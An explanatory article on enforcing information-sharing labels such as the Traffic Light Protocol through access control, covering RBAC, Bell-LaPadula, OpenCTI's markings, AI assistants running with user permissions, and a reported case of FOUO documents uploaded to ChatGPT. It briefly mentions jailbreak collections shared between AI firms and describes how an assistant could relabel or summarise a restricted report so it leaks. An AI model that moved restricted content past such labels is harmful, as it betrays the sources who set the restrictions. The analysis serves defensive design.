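# Enforcing information-sharing restrictions in AI systems through access control

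## Sharing labels, roles and who enforces them

Sensitive information often carries a sharing label, which specifies who may receive it. Examples include "Confidential" and TLP:AMBER, which belongs to the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour-coded scheme that security teams use when they exchange warnings. The person or organisation that first shares the information, called the source, chooses the label. Traditionally, enforcement depends on recipient discretion, which means that whoever holds the document decides whether someone else may have it. Under system-level enforcement, software outside the recipient's control checks the label and permits or blocks the access or transfer. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when the US military wanted to keep files of different secrecy levels on one shared computer. The theory now has to cover AI models that read, combine and rewrite documents on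 request.

Suppose a supplier has a break-in and sends a customer a report about it, labelled for the customer's incident response team only. Ruth is on that team and receives the report. Owen, who manages the supplier's account, is not on the team and has a meeting with the supplier in an hour. Ruth asks the AI assistant in her office software to summarize the report in half a page for Owen.

Ruth may read the report, and presumably a program that works for her may too. Permission to share it is separate, and under this label she may not pass on either the file or a summary of it. A further question is whether anyone at the supplier or in Ruth's company could find out next month that the contents reached Owen.

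Letting someone read information without letting them pass it on is an old problem in computer security. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the conditions for releasing information from control over it after release, which they called putting strings on information. Their example was a taxpayer who shows his income to a tax adviser but does not want the adviser to pass the figures to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that few computer systems could enforce such a restriction and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

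### Four ways to decide who may read

Discretionary access control (DAC) lets the user who controls a file decide who can access it. Under the US Defense Department's 1983 security criteria, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) quote in *Role-Based Access Controls*, a DAC system restricts access by the identity of users and groups, and a user who holds a permission can pass it on, perhaps indirectly, to anyone else. A shared folder whose members can invite others works this way. This is convenient, but it makes it hard to determine even who can read a file. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether someone named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he can change the list of people who have it, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

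Under mandatory access control (MAC), ordinary users do not decide who gets access. Each document has a sensitivity label, each user has a clearance, and the system compares the two. A file's owner cannot waive the result. Military systems combine MAC with discretionary access control. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987) describes the usual division, in which the clearance check is mandatory but users have discretion to judge whether a cleared colleague needs a particular file for his work.

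Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that neither method suited companies and civilian agencies. Employees there rarely own the information they work with, so it makes little sense for them to decide who else gets it, and few such organisations sort their files into military secrecy levels. Role-based access control (RBAC) bases access on a person's job. An administrator attaches permissions to roles such as teller, pharmacist or loan officer, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. Ferraiolo and Kuhn classed RBAC as a form of mandatory control, though one without secrecy levels, because users cannot pass their permissions on. A doctor, for example, cannot give a nurse the right to prescribe. According to NIST, the US standards institute where both of them worked, RBAC became an American industry standard in 2004.

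Attribute-based access control (ABAC) checks facts about the user, the document and the circumstances against a written policy. *LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who may open patient records only during working hours and on hospital premises. Roles alone cannot express that condition well, and organisations that try to make them do so tend to end up with an unmanageable number of roles. The drawback of ABAC is that somebody has to define all the attributes and keep them correct.

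### The RBAC rule

The exact rule comes from a draft standard by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, for instance to read the incident report. Two relations hold everything together. UA lists which users have which roles, and PA lists which permissions belong to which roles. When a user logs in she opens a session s and activates some or all of her roles. In lightly simplified notation:

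active(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

s may perform op on o ⇔ there is a role r with r ∈ active(s) and ((op, o), r) ∈ PA

A user can activate only roles that an administrator has assigned to her, and she may perform an action if and only if at least one of her active roles permits it.

Ruth's company might have two roles. Responders may read the incident report and the customer list; account managers may read the customer list and the price list. A third employee, Ines, holds both roles but has activated only one this morning.

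| User | Assigned roles | Active now | Incident report | Customer list | Price list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Responder | Responder | read | read | no |
| Owen | Account manager | Account manager | no | read | read |
| Ines | Responder, Account manager | Account manager | no | read | read |

If Ines also activates the responder role, she can read all three documents. Roles only add access, because the draft has no negative permissions. An administrator can forbid the combination with a separate constraint, which consists of a set of roles and a number n. No session may have n or more roles from the set active at once. With these two roles and n = 2, Ines could still do both jobs, but not in the same session.

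Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 paper states its access rule with "only if". The right role is required for access but does not guarantee it, and a system may add further conditions. Their example is a trainee supervisor who holds the supervisor role with some of its functions switched off. A check on a sharing label could be another such condition. The access function in the 2001 draft uses "if and only if", so a label check has to happen outside it.

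### What the reader does next

Under the rule, Ruth can open the report because she has the responder role. The assistant then writes half a page of new text and puts it in a message to Owen. PA has no entry for that text because it did not exist when the administrator wrote the list. Owen opens the message, which he is allowed to do because it is in his own mailbox. The sharing label is violated even though every access check was correct.

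This is because RBAC attaches permissions to objects, while a sharing label restricts information, which moves from one object to another whenever somebody copies or retells it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn are right that users under RBAC cannot pass on their permissions, but Ruth can pass on the content without them.

A company can narrow the gap within RBAC. In the 1992 version, a role carries "transactions", each of which ties a program to the data it works on. A bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need the same read and write access to a savings file but have different transactions, one for deposits and the other for corrections. Similarly, the company could give Ruth a program that displays the report but can't copy or send it. This works as long as she has no other program that can read the report, such as an assistant with access to her files. *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1998)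 also shows how to configure roles to enforce the mandatory controls described next. An ordinary installation, with roles named after jobs and permissions to open folders, doesn't enforce those controls.

The classic treatment of the problem is the Bell-LaPadula model, which its two inventors developed at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, begin with reading. A subject S may have access to an object O only if

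clearance(S) ≥ classification(O) and categories(S) ⊇ categories(O)

The categories are need-to-know groups such as project names, so a high clearance alone does not give access to everything. Restricting reads this way is not enough. If a program adds text to a file less secret than the text itself, anyone cleared for the file can then read that text, even though every read obeys the rule.

A second rule, the *-property ("star property"), therefore governs writing. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) states that when a subject has one object open for reading and another for writing, the second object's level must dominate the first's, meaning that its classification must be at least as high and its categories must include all of the first's. Together, the two rules amount to "no read up, no write down". Checking every open object against every other is laborious, so Bell gave each subject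 a current level. The subject may read at or below that level and append at or above it, so each new request takes a single comparison.

Jordan's guide uses an example to show why the writing rule has to bind programs as well as people. An honest user, Doe, has a sensitive file that only he can read. A dishonest user, Drake, writes a useful utility with a hidden function and persuades Doe to run it. On most systems a program inherits the rights of the user who runs it, so the utility can read Doe's file and copy the contents into a file that Drake has prepared. Discretionary control permits every step. If the system has two levels and enforces the *-property, the program can still read Doe's file, but it runs at the sensitive level, so the system blocks it from writing to Drake's non-sensitive file. Jordan concluded that discretionary control prevents accidents but restrains only honest users.

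The result would be the same for Ruth, whose assistant could not write to Owen's mailbox at all with the report open. This protects the supplier, but it is crude. The check uses only levels, not the text, so it would block even a message that contained nothing from the report. The protection is also incomplete. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that such controls do not cover covert channels, which are ways of signalling through something other than an ordinary read or write.

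A working organisation therefore needs exceptions. Bell exempted "trustworthy" subjects from the *-property, provided someone first shows that they will not cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. The other exception is declassification, an authorised decision to release information more widely than its label allows. The model gives little guidance on who should make that decision. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system remains secure, by their definition, when someone lowers a document's classification, because anyone cleared to read it before is still cleared to read it. McLean (1987) objected to defenders of the model that it contains no principle against changing an object's level, though he thought an absolute ban would be too restrictive. The protection a label gives therefore seems to depend largely on the procedure for changing it.

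Bell-LaPadula is also hard to apply to the supplier's report because its rules are uniform and the customer's own administrators would run them, whereas a sharing label expresses what the supplier wants. Originator control (ORCON), which began as a marking on paper documents in the US intelligence services, is closer to a sharing label. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) defines it as a policy under which recipients need the originator's approval before they pass on a document, or a new document that includes it. The restriction follows the information into derived documents, as in mandatory control, but the originator can set it separately for each person and each document. Unlike in discretionary control, a recipient cannot change the terms, even on her own copy. *Beyond the pale of MAC and DAC* (McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo, 1990) had already proposed a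 similar owner-retained control because the intelligence services had needs that neither mandatory nor discretionary control could meet.

Inside one organisation, enforcement is fairly simple. If Ruth wants Owen to have the report, a central authority checks whether Owen is on the originator's list. The supplier and its customer have no such authority in common. Park and Sandhu proposed sending the document in an encrypted container that opens only inside a trusted program on the recipient's machine, with a licence that the originator has signed. The originator may also delegate the power to issue further licences. They admitted that it is hard to build a program that stays trustworthy on a computer whose owner wants to defeat it. An assistant's paraphrase also might not contain a single sentence of the original, so the software would need some other way to trace where the text came from.

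### The parts of an enforcement system

All the rules above depend on the login step correctly identifying who is asking. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a principal and also treat it as the unit of accountability, so a mistaken identity undermines both the access decision and any later investigation.

The label must be in a form that software can compare. A red "Confidential" at the top of a page informs Ruth, but it has no effect on a mail server that doesn't process it. The policy decision is a function that takes an identity, a label and a requested action, and returns yes or no. The RBAC rule and the Bell-LaPadula conditions are both examples of such functions.

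The enforcement point is the software between the requester and the data that carries out the decision. Bell and LaPadula warned that their theorem does not apply unless the system guarantees that nothing can bypass the rule. Ruth's company needs at least two enforcement points, one at the document store, where the report opens, and one where messages leave. Many of the difficulties with sharing labels arise because a system has only the first.

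The last component is the access log, which records who or what opened which information, when, and under which permission. It doesn't prevent access by itself, but without it the supplier cannot check afterwards who accessed the information.

A designer also has to decide what happens when something is missing, such as a document's label. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. This standard is demanding for labels, because every unlabelled file is unreadable until someone labels it.

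### What an AI model changes

Bell and LaPadula described subjects as running programs that act as surrogates for users, and an AI assistant fits that description well. Jordan's warning about inherited rights also applies. An assistant that runs with Ruth's permissions can open whatever she can, including folders she has forgotten or never knew she could open. Drake needed a hidden function and a gullible colleague to move Doe's data, but a helpful-sounding request could be enough to get Ruth's assistant to move hers.

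Some assistants have wider permissions than the person they serve. If a company connects one assistant to the whole document store through a single account so that it can answer everyone, the store checks the assistant's identity and not the employee's. Owen could then ask the assistant about the break-in himself, without going through Ruth. To prevent this, the system has to pass the identity of the person asking to every check. In the 2001 draft standard, Ferraiolo and colleagues noted that a "user" could include intelligent autonomous agents, but they limited the term to human beings for simplicity, which left open how to treat assistants.

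A model may also draw on several documents with different labels for one answer, which then needs a label of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of everything a job had read and marked all its output with the highest level. Where labels name groups of people, the same idea limits an answer to people entitled to read every source it uses. In the table, only Ines may read both the incident report and the price list, so only she may see an answer that uses both. Over a long session, such a rule could leave an assistant with output that hardly anyone may see. Methods that track labels more finely exist, but they need software around the model to do the tracking.

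*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has no built-in notion of who is asking, and that its answers are probabilistic, so rewording a question can change the result. In the paper's example, a clinician and an office clerk ask the same question about a patient. The clinician should get the medical summary and the clerk should get a refusal, but nothing in the question distinguishes them. The model therefore has to be given the user's role from outside, or a check outside the model has to apply it.

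The log also gets harder to read. If the assistant works under Ruth's name, the document store records that Ruth opened the report, which she was entitled to do. To learn that the report's contents went to Owen, the supplier would need a second record linking the summary to the report and to him.

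## The Traffic Light Protocol and a platform that enforces it

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published TLP 2.0, the current version of the Traffic Light Protocol, in August 2022. By then incident responders had been using the protocol for nearly two decades, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

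FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else; at a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
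| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Recipients may pass on AMBER information only to protect their organisation and its clients and to prevent further harm. "Clients" are people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so most ordinary customers don't count. A community is a looser group with common goals, practices and informal trust. If the source doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cybersecurity.

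The supplier in the previous section wanted to keep its report inside the customer's incident response team, and none of the labels quite matches that. Under TLP:RED, Ruth could not show the report to a teammate who joined the case a day later. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, she could share it with anyone in the company who needs to know, and Owen might argue that he does. FIRST lets sources add their own restrictions, which recipients must also obey, so the supplier would probably use TLP:AMBER+STRICT and add a line limiting the report to the team.

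### Recipients apply the boundaries

The standard relies on recipients' discretion. FIRST describes the labels as sharing boundaries "to be applied by the recipients" and makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the rules and can follow them. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission. The principle is the same as in originator control, but the standard lacks the encrypted container and signed licence that Park and Sandhu wanted for enforcement. Most of the detailed instructions concern human readers. For instance, the label should go in an email's subject line and must appear in the header and footer of every page of a document.

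FIRST lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how to apply TLP, as long as they stay within the standard. As a result, people and software can end up using different versions. CISA moved to TLP 2.0 on 1 November 2022 but announced that its automated service for exchanging threat indicators would stay on version 1.0 until October 2024 (CISA, 2022). Version 1.0 has no AMBER+STRICT label, so under that plan a company could use the label in emails to CISA almost two years before it could do so through the automated service.

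CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* states that TLP is not a "control marking" or classification scheme. That wording comes from TLP version 1.0, which CERT/CC's *Traffic Light Protocol* reproduces. Version 2.0 omits "control marking" and calls TLP "not a formal classification scheme". US intelligence agencies use control markings, such as ORCON, for restrictions that their staff have an official duty to obey, but TLP creates no such duty. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes it as a globally accepted practice that is not legally binding. Someone who ignores a label may lose the source's trust, but any legal penalty has to come from a contract or a law.

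TLP also treats a missing label differently from an access control system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems deny access by default. For spoken discussions, CISA advises participants to assume TLP:CLEAR if the speaker doesn't mention a label, which means they may share the information with anyone.

### Warnings about AI systems

AI companies have begun to exchange warnings through similar arrangements. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 invites AI developers and adopters to report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and it relies on TLP to govern how those reports are shared. A company that reports a flaw can use a TLP label to limit who else learns of it, but this works only if the recipients respect the label.

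The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a private channel for sharing information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) describes an agreement that limits sharing to member firms and to three subjects: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

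A later brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), adds a list of nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a member may use what it receives to test its models or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. TLP has no such list, since its labels restrict who receives the information, not how they use it. Restrictions on use are also harder to enforce with access control. An access check that lets a safety researcher open a collection of jailbreaks for a permitted test will also let her open it later for something else.

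The Forum publishes nothing on enforcement. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" has kept the exchange secure and confidential. Neither this update nor the brief explains whether the documents carry labels, who inside a member firm may open them, or whether anyone logs access. The Forum may well have such controls, but outsiders currently have to take the confidentiality on trust, even though the members compete with each other and the material can be commercially sensitive. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that these three members were using the Forum to share information about rivals who copy their models.

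### How OpenCTI turns a label into a permission

OpenCTI, developed by the French company Filigran, is an open-source platform for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. It stores reports, malware, internet addresses and other items as separate, linked objects. It includes the TLP labels by default and enforces them. The *Marking restriction* page of its manual explains the mechanism.

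An administrator starts with a list of markings, OpenCTI's word for labels. Each marking has a type, a name, a colour and an order. The TLP markings share a type, and their order rises from CLEAR to RED. Another type is the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), which limits what recipients may do with information. PAP:RED, for example, rules out any action the attacker could detect.

The administrator then decides which markings each group of users may see. Access to one marking includes the lower markings of the same type, so a group with access to TLP:AMBER can also read GREEN and CLEAR. Users get both their access and their roles from their groups. Their roles determine whether they can edit, delete or export what they see.

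When somebody opens an object, the platform checks every marking on it. Access to one of them is not enough. In symbols, for a user u and an object o:

u may read o ⇔ for every marking m on o, some group of u allows a marking a with type(a) = type(m) and order(a) ≥ order(m)

This looks much like the Bell-LaPadula rule for reading, with a separate clearance for each type of marking. An object without markings therefore passes the check for everyone with general access to the platform's knowledge. An administrator can reduce that risk by setting default markings for new objects.

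If an object acquires two markings of the same type, the platform keeps the higher one. OpenCTI's *Data segregation*, an older version of the same manual page, gives the example of an analyst merging a record marked TLP:CLEAR and PAP:CLEAR with one marked TLP:GREEN and PAP:RED. The merged record is marked TLP:GREEN and PAP:RED. The same rule stops automatic imports from lowering a marking. If an analyst has marked an address TLP:AMBER and a public feed later delivers it with a lower marking, the address stays TLP:AMBER.

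For each group and type of marking, an administrator can also set the highest marking that members may share through public dashboards or file exports. If Ruth's group had access up to TLP:RED but a sharing limit of TLP:GREEN, she could read the supplier's report on screen but not export it to a file. This separates permission to read from permission to share, which ordinary RBAC doesn't do. The limit is optional, and by default a group can share every marking it has access to.

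Some users are exempt from these restrictions. OpenCTI's *Users and Role Based Access Control* lists a capability, "Bypass all capabilities", that lets its holders bypass "everything including data segregation and enforcements". Filigran's *How to use Role-Based Access Controls (RBAC) in OpenCTI* recommends it for administrators. A source who sends a TLP:RED report to one analyst should therefore assume that the administrators of the analyst's platform can read it too.

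### One report and three users

Suppose Ruth's company stores the supplier's report in OpenCTI with two markings, TLP:AMBER+STRICT and PAP:RED. The company has three user groups. Responders have access up to TLP:RED and PAP:RED. Account managers have access up to TLP:AMBER+STRICT, because the administrator reasoned that they all belong to the organisation, but only up to PAP:GREEN. Network operations staff, who work on live systems, have access up to PAP:RED but only up to TLP:GREEN. Leila, a new colleague, has moved from account management to network operations, but nobody has removed her from her old group.

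| User | Groups | Highest TLP | Highest PAP | Passes TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Passes PAP:RED | Can open the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Responders | RED | RED | yes | yes | yes |
| Owen | Account managers | AMBER+STRICT | GREEN | yes | no | no |
| Leila | Account managers, Network operations | AMBER+STRICT | RED | yes | yes | yes |

Ruth's result is the intended one. The platform also keeps Owen out, but for a reason unrelated to the supplier's wishes. He passes the TLP check and fails only the PAP check, which concerns what people do with the information. If the supplier had not added PAP:RED, Owen could open the report.

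Leila can read the report even though neither of her groups alone would give her access. The platform checks each marking separately, so one group can supply the TLP access and another the PAP access. In Filigran's own example, which has only one type of marking, a user in two groups can see everything up to the higher of their two limits. OpenCTI's *Organization segregation* states the general principle that the most permissive combination of memberships wins. OpenCTI's manual describes no counterpart to the constraint that could stop Ines from combining her roles. To know what Leila can read, an administrator has to check all her groups together.

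### MISP keeps the label and the permission apart

MISP, another open-source platform for exchanging threat data, instead gives each event (a record of an incident or campaign) a distribution setting. The options are the user's own organisation, "this community only", "connected communities", all communities, or a sharing group, an explicit list of organisations. The server uses this setting to determine who can see the event and which other servers receive it. The reach shrinks with each transfer. An event set to "connected communities" becomes "this community only" when it arrives at the next server, so it can't spread indefinitely.

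A TLP label in MISP is a tag, and by default it does not affect distribution. A careless user can tag an event TLP:RED and still distribute it to all communities, though an administrator can add filters that stop events with certain tags from leaving the server.

OpenCTI's labels have the advantage of controlling access, but a wrong label also does more damage there than in MISP. Mistakenly marking an object TLP:CLEAR in OpenCTI opens it to every group with access to CLEAR, whereas in MISP the mistake misleads readers but leaves the distribution setting unchanged. MISP also lets software determine who belongs to a community, because its communities consist of organisations on particular servers. TLP defines a community by common goals and informal trust, which software can't look up.

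### What software cannot work out from the label

Some parts of TLP are easy to implement in software. A staff directory shows who belongs to the organisation, and a list of contracts could show who its clients are. But "need to know" depends on what a person is trying to do, and neither the label nor the directory contains that information. CISA gives examples in which the same AMBER report may be shared in some circumstances but not others. An employee of a multinational may pass it to a subsidiary if her organisation provides cybersecurity services to that subsidiary. The managers of an industry sharing group may forward an AMBER report to the members if somebody sent it to the group, but an ordinary member may not. OpenCTI handles this by letting an administrator decide in advance which groups may see AMBER, so the administrator has to guess who will need to know, and the same guess applies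 to every AMBER object in the database.

The mismatch is worst for TLP:RED. The standard restricts a RED warning to the individuals who received it. OpenCTI enforces the order of the colours correctly, but by default it lets a group with access to TLP:RED read all RED objects, including warnings from conversations its members had no part in. If five sources each give a different analyst a RED warning, and all five analysts belong to the responders group, each analyst can read all five warnings.

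OpenCTI can restrict a report to named users, groups or organisations, which it calls authorised members. OpenCTI warns that the restriction applies to the report but not to the objects inside it. An internet address in a restricted report may therefore remain visible elsewhere, so someone who wants to protect a whole RED warning has to consider its contents as well. The accounts that import and enrich data automatically also bypass the list of authorised members by default.

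When several organisations share one platform, OpenCTI's paid edition adds a second check. A user needs sufficient marking access and must also belong to an organisation that the object has been shared with. Without this check, two clients with access to TLP:AMBER would see each other's AMBER reports. Users in the organisation that runs the platform still see everything their markings allow. Sharing objects with other organisations requires a particular capability, which OpenCTI advises administrators to give to few people because it is effectively the permission to "leak/share data".

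A user who discovers that the platform is hiding an object can request access and give a reason. If the administrator has set up this procedure, a designated person in the owning organisation accepts or declines the request, and accepting it shares the object immediately. This returns the need-to-know decision to a person, which seems right. But that person's approval isn't necessarily the permission that TLP requires. If the supplier wrote the report and Ruth's company uploaded it, the request goes to someone at Ruth's company, not to the supplier.

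A smaller problem is that some labels should change when a report is passed on. CISA advises government staff who pass an AMBER report to a client to mark it TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so that the client doesn't send it on to its own clients. OpenCTI can't easily do this on a shared platform because, according to its *How to Share Data With Organizations*, only one version of each object exists, however many organisations can see it. Raising the marking for the client therefore raises it for everyone, while leaving it at AMBER allows the client to share the report with its own clients.

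### Leaving the platform

OpenCTI cannot control an object after it leaves the platform. A PDF of the report may have TLP:AMBER+STRICT at the top of every page, but the platform no longer enforces that label. The recipient is again just obliged to follow it, as FIRST describes.

The sharing limit is therefore important, but it covers only some of the ways information can leave the platform. The ones OpenCTI's manual mentions are public dashboards and file exports. A person who can see a report can also retype it, photograph it or describe it on the phone. Bell's rule for writing would prevent some copying inside the platform, because someone with a RED report open could not write to a GREEN object. The manual describes no such rule. An analyst can read a RED report and put its main point in a new note with a lower marking.

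Editors can also change the marking itself. If an editor manually adds a marking of the same type but a different order, the platform requires confirmation from the editor but not from the source. OpenCTI works like mandatory access control for readers, who can't change their own clearance, but is closer to discretionary control for anyone with editing rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35210* (2026) records that a flaw in earlier versions even let users with editing rights get around the marking restrictions and remove labels such as TLP:RED, until the developers fixed it.

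Labels can trigger sharing as well as prevent it. For public information, OpenCTI recommends an automatic workflow that shares new or updated TLP:CLEAR objects with every organisation on the platform. This saves a lot of work, but if someone changed an object's label to CLEAR by mistake, the workflow would share it with all of them without review.

### The AI assistant's permissions

In June 2026 Filigran launched XTM One. SiliconANGLE's *Filigran launches XTM One to automate threat exposure management with AI agents* (2026) describes it as a layer that coordinates AI agents across the company's products. It also lets outside AI programs, such as Claude Desktop, work with OpenCTI. According to OpenCTI's *MCP server*, each time such a program uses a tool, XTM One signs a short-lived token for the calling user, and the operation runs with that user's permissions, markings and audit trail. If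 Owen asks an assistant about the break-in, it can retrieve only what Owen could open himself. This avoids the danger of an assistant that uses one powerful account to answer everybody.

However, the design doesn't control what happens to the answer. If Ruth's assistant summarizes the AMBER+STRICT report and saves the summary as a note, the platform's rule about keeping the highest marking doesn't obviously help, because that rule applies when markings meet on one object. Some files that Microsoft's Copilot generates inherit the markings of their sources, but the manual doesn't describe a similar rule for summaries. The note would get whatever marking the assistant or the default settings supply.

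The assistant can also use tools that add or remove TLP markings, create and delete objects, and change the contents of reports. OpenCTI doesn't let it administer users, groups, roles or workflows. An assistant that works for Ruth therefore can't give Owen a higher clearance, but if Ruth has editing rights, it could lower the report's label to one that Owen can already read, with the same effect on the supplier. On a platform with the automatic workflow for public information, changing the label to TLP:CLEAR would send the report to every organisation.

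OpenCTI's built-in chatbot needs the user's approval before it runs some tools. According to *Interactions using AI (chatbot)*, a page that Filigran marks as under construction, the chatbot stops and displays the tool's name and the arguments it would use. The user can choose "Approve" to let the tool run once, "Decline" to stop it, or "Yes, always" to run it and save a preference so that the chatbot won't ask about that tool again. A user who declines can add a reason so that the assistant can adapt.

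The saved preference applies to later conversations and unattended scheduled runs until the user revokes it. Ruth might choose "Yes, always" for a tool that edits markings so that she doesn't have to approve each correction to thirty wrongly labelled addresses. Months later, a scheduled run could use the same tool on the supplier's report without asking her, because the preference covers every use of the tool, whatever the object or label. It would be safer to tie a standing approval to a maximum marking, as OpenCTI already does for exports.

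Administrators choose in XTM One which tools need approval. If they choose none, users never see the approval prompt. Features that run with no user present, such as an AI agent inside an automatic workflow, can't display the prompt, so they stop and report that they needed approval. The page doesn't cover the assistant's permission to read. Its description of the prompt also doesn't suggest that users see the markings of the documents a proposed action draws on, so someone approving a new note would have to recognise for herself that the text came from a restricted report.

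Where the model runs also matters. OpenCTI's *Ask AI* describes an earlier set of features that put platform data directly into the prompt. Customers can send these prompts to Filigran's AI service, to OpenAI or Mistral, or to a model on their own machines. With the first two options, the report's text leaves the company. In its September 2022 guide, CISA says that an organisation may not share AMBER or AMBER+STRICT information with outside service providers, including cybersecurity providers, without permission. The guide doesn't mention language models. Many companies presumably regard a hosted model as part of their own systems, as they do with hosted email, and the standard doesn't settle whether they are right. A cautious company could run the model locally or ask the source to add a line that permits a named provider.

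The audit trail helps only partly. Outside AI programs act under the user's name, so the log should connect each retrieval to a person. OpenCTI lets administrators decide who may read the activity log, but the log belongs to Ruth's company, and TLP gives the supplier no right to see it.

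## Restricted documents pasted into chatbots

On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only" (FOUO). Politico cited four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. CISA advises others on using TLP, so unfamiliarity with sharing labels probably doesn't explain the uploads.

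### What the marking required

DHS uses the label For Official Use Only (FOUO) for sensitive information that no specific law already protects. Its directive *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004, later revised) makes whoever holds a document responsible for deciding whether someone else needs to know its contents. A holder who is unsure asks a supervisor or the originator. The directive prohibits giving the information to unauthorised people in any form, sending it to personal email accounts or posting it on public websites. Staff who break these rules may face disciplinary action.

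This leaves sharing to the recipient's discretion, as TLP does. FOUO is stricter about missing labels, though, because a holder who knows that unmarked material is FOUO must still protect it. The directive also requires any computer system that stores FOUO information to be certified under federal and DHS standards. It long predates chatbots, but a public chatbot that keeps what users type would presumably need that certification too.

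### The block, the exception and the alerts

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began letting employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT, but only with publicly available information (Boyce, 2024, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*). It launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, in December 2024. By June 2025 a new DHS policy barred members of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, from using commercial chatbots for work (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). They could use three federal tools instead. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists For Official Use Only (FOUO) information among the types of data DHSChat accepts.

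Gottumukkala arrived at CISA in May 2025, when DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees. *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), TechRepublic's summary of Politico's report, says he asked for special permission to use it soon after he arrived, and received it. In August, cybersecurity sensors detected uploads and generated automated warnings, including several in the first week, according to one official.

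Senior DHS officials then began an internal review of whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Gottumukkala went through the material with them. He also met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel in August to discuss the proper handling of FOUO documents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Cyber Chief Flagged for Uploading Sensitive Files to Public ChatGPT*. DHS policy requires the department to investigate the "cause and effect" of such an exposure and decide whether to discipline anyone. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

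CISA confirmed part of this account in a statement quoted in Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*. Its spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. She said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. In the quoted passages, she neither confirmed nor denied that he uploaded marked documents.

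The mid-July date is hard to reconcile with alerts in August. CISA's statement can't disprove the officials' timeline by itself, because CISA is the agency under scrutiny, though International Business Times UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats it as doing so. One side may be wrong, or both may be right and the alerts came two weeks or more after the last upload, which would mean that detection was slow. The alert records and the history of the ChatGPT account should settle the question.

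Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested such records in a letter to Gottumukkala on 5 February. The letter contained eight questions, with answers due two weeks later. Grassley asked whether the report was accurate, why Gottumukkala had sought permission, and what the "short-term and limited" scope was meant to be and what it was in practice. He also requested any guidance Gottumukkala had received, a copy of every uploaded document and the unredacted review. The remaining questions were whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents and whether Gottumukkala still used public ChatGPT for official business.

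Nick Andersen replaced Gottumukkala as acting director later that month, as CBS News' *Trump nominee to lead nation's cyber agency removed from post* reported. In June, Grassley (2026) wrote to Andersen about a different leak. He mentioned his earlier letter, still described the matter as "allegations" and didn't refer to any reply.

### Why the marking did not stop the upload

If the officials' account is correct, the marking was there for Gottumukkala to read, but it didn't prevent the upload. The control that could have prevented it was the block on ChatGPT, and as far as the published accounts show, that block depended on who the user was:

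u may use ChatGPT ⇔ u has an exception

This rule has no term for the document. Once CISA granted the exception, Gottumukkala could reach the site with a press release or with a contract marked FOUO, and it was up to him to treat them differently. The exception therefore returned the decision to the recipient. A rule that also checked the label would look like this:

u may send document d to ChatGPT ⇔ u has an exception and label(d) permits ChatGPT

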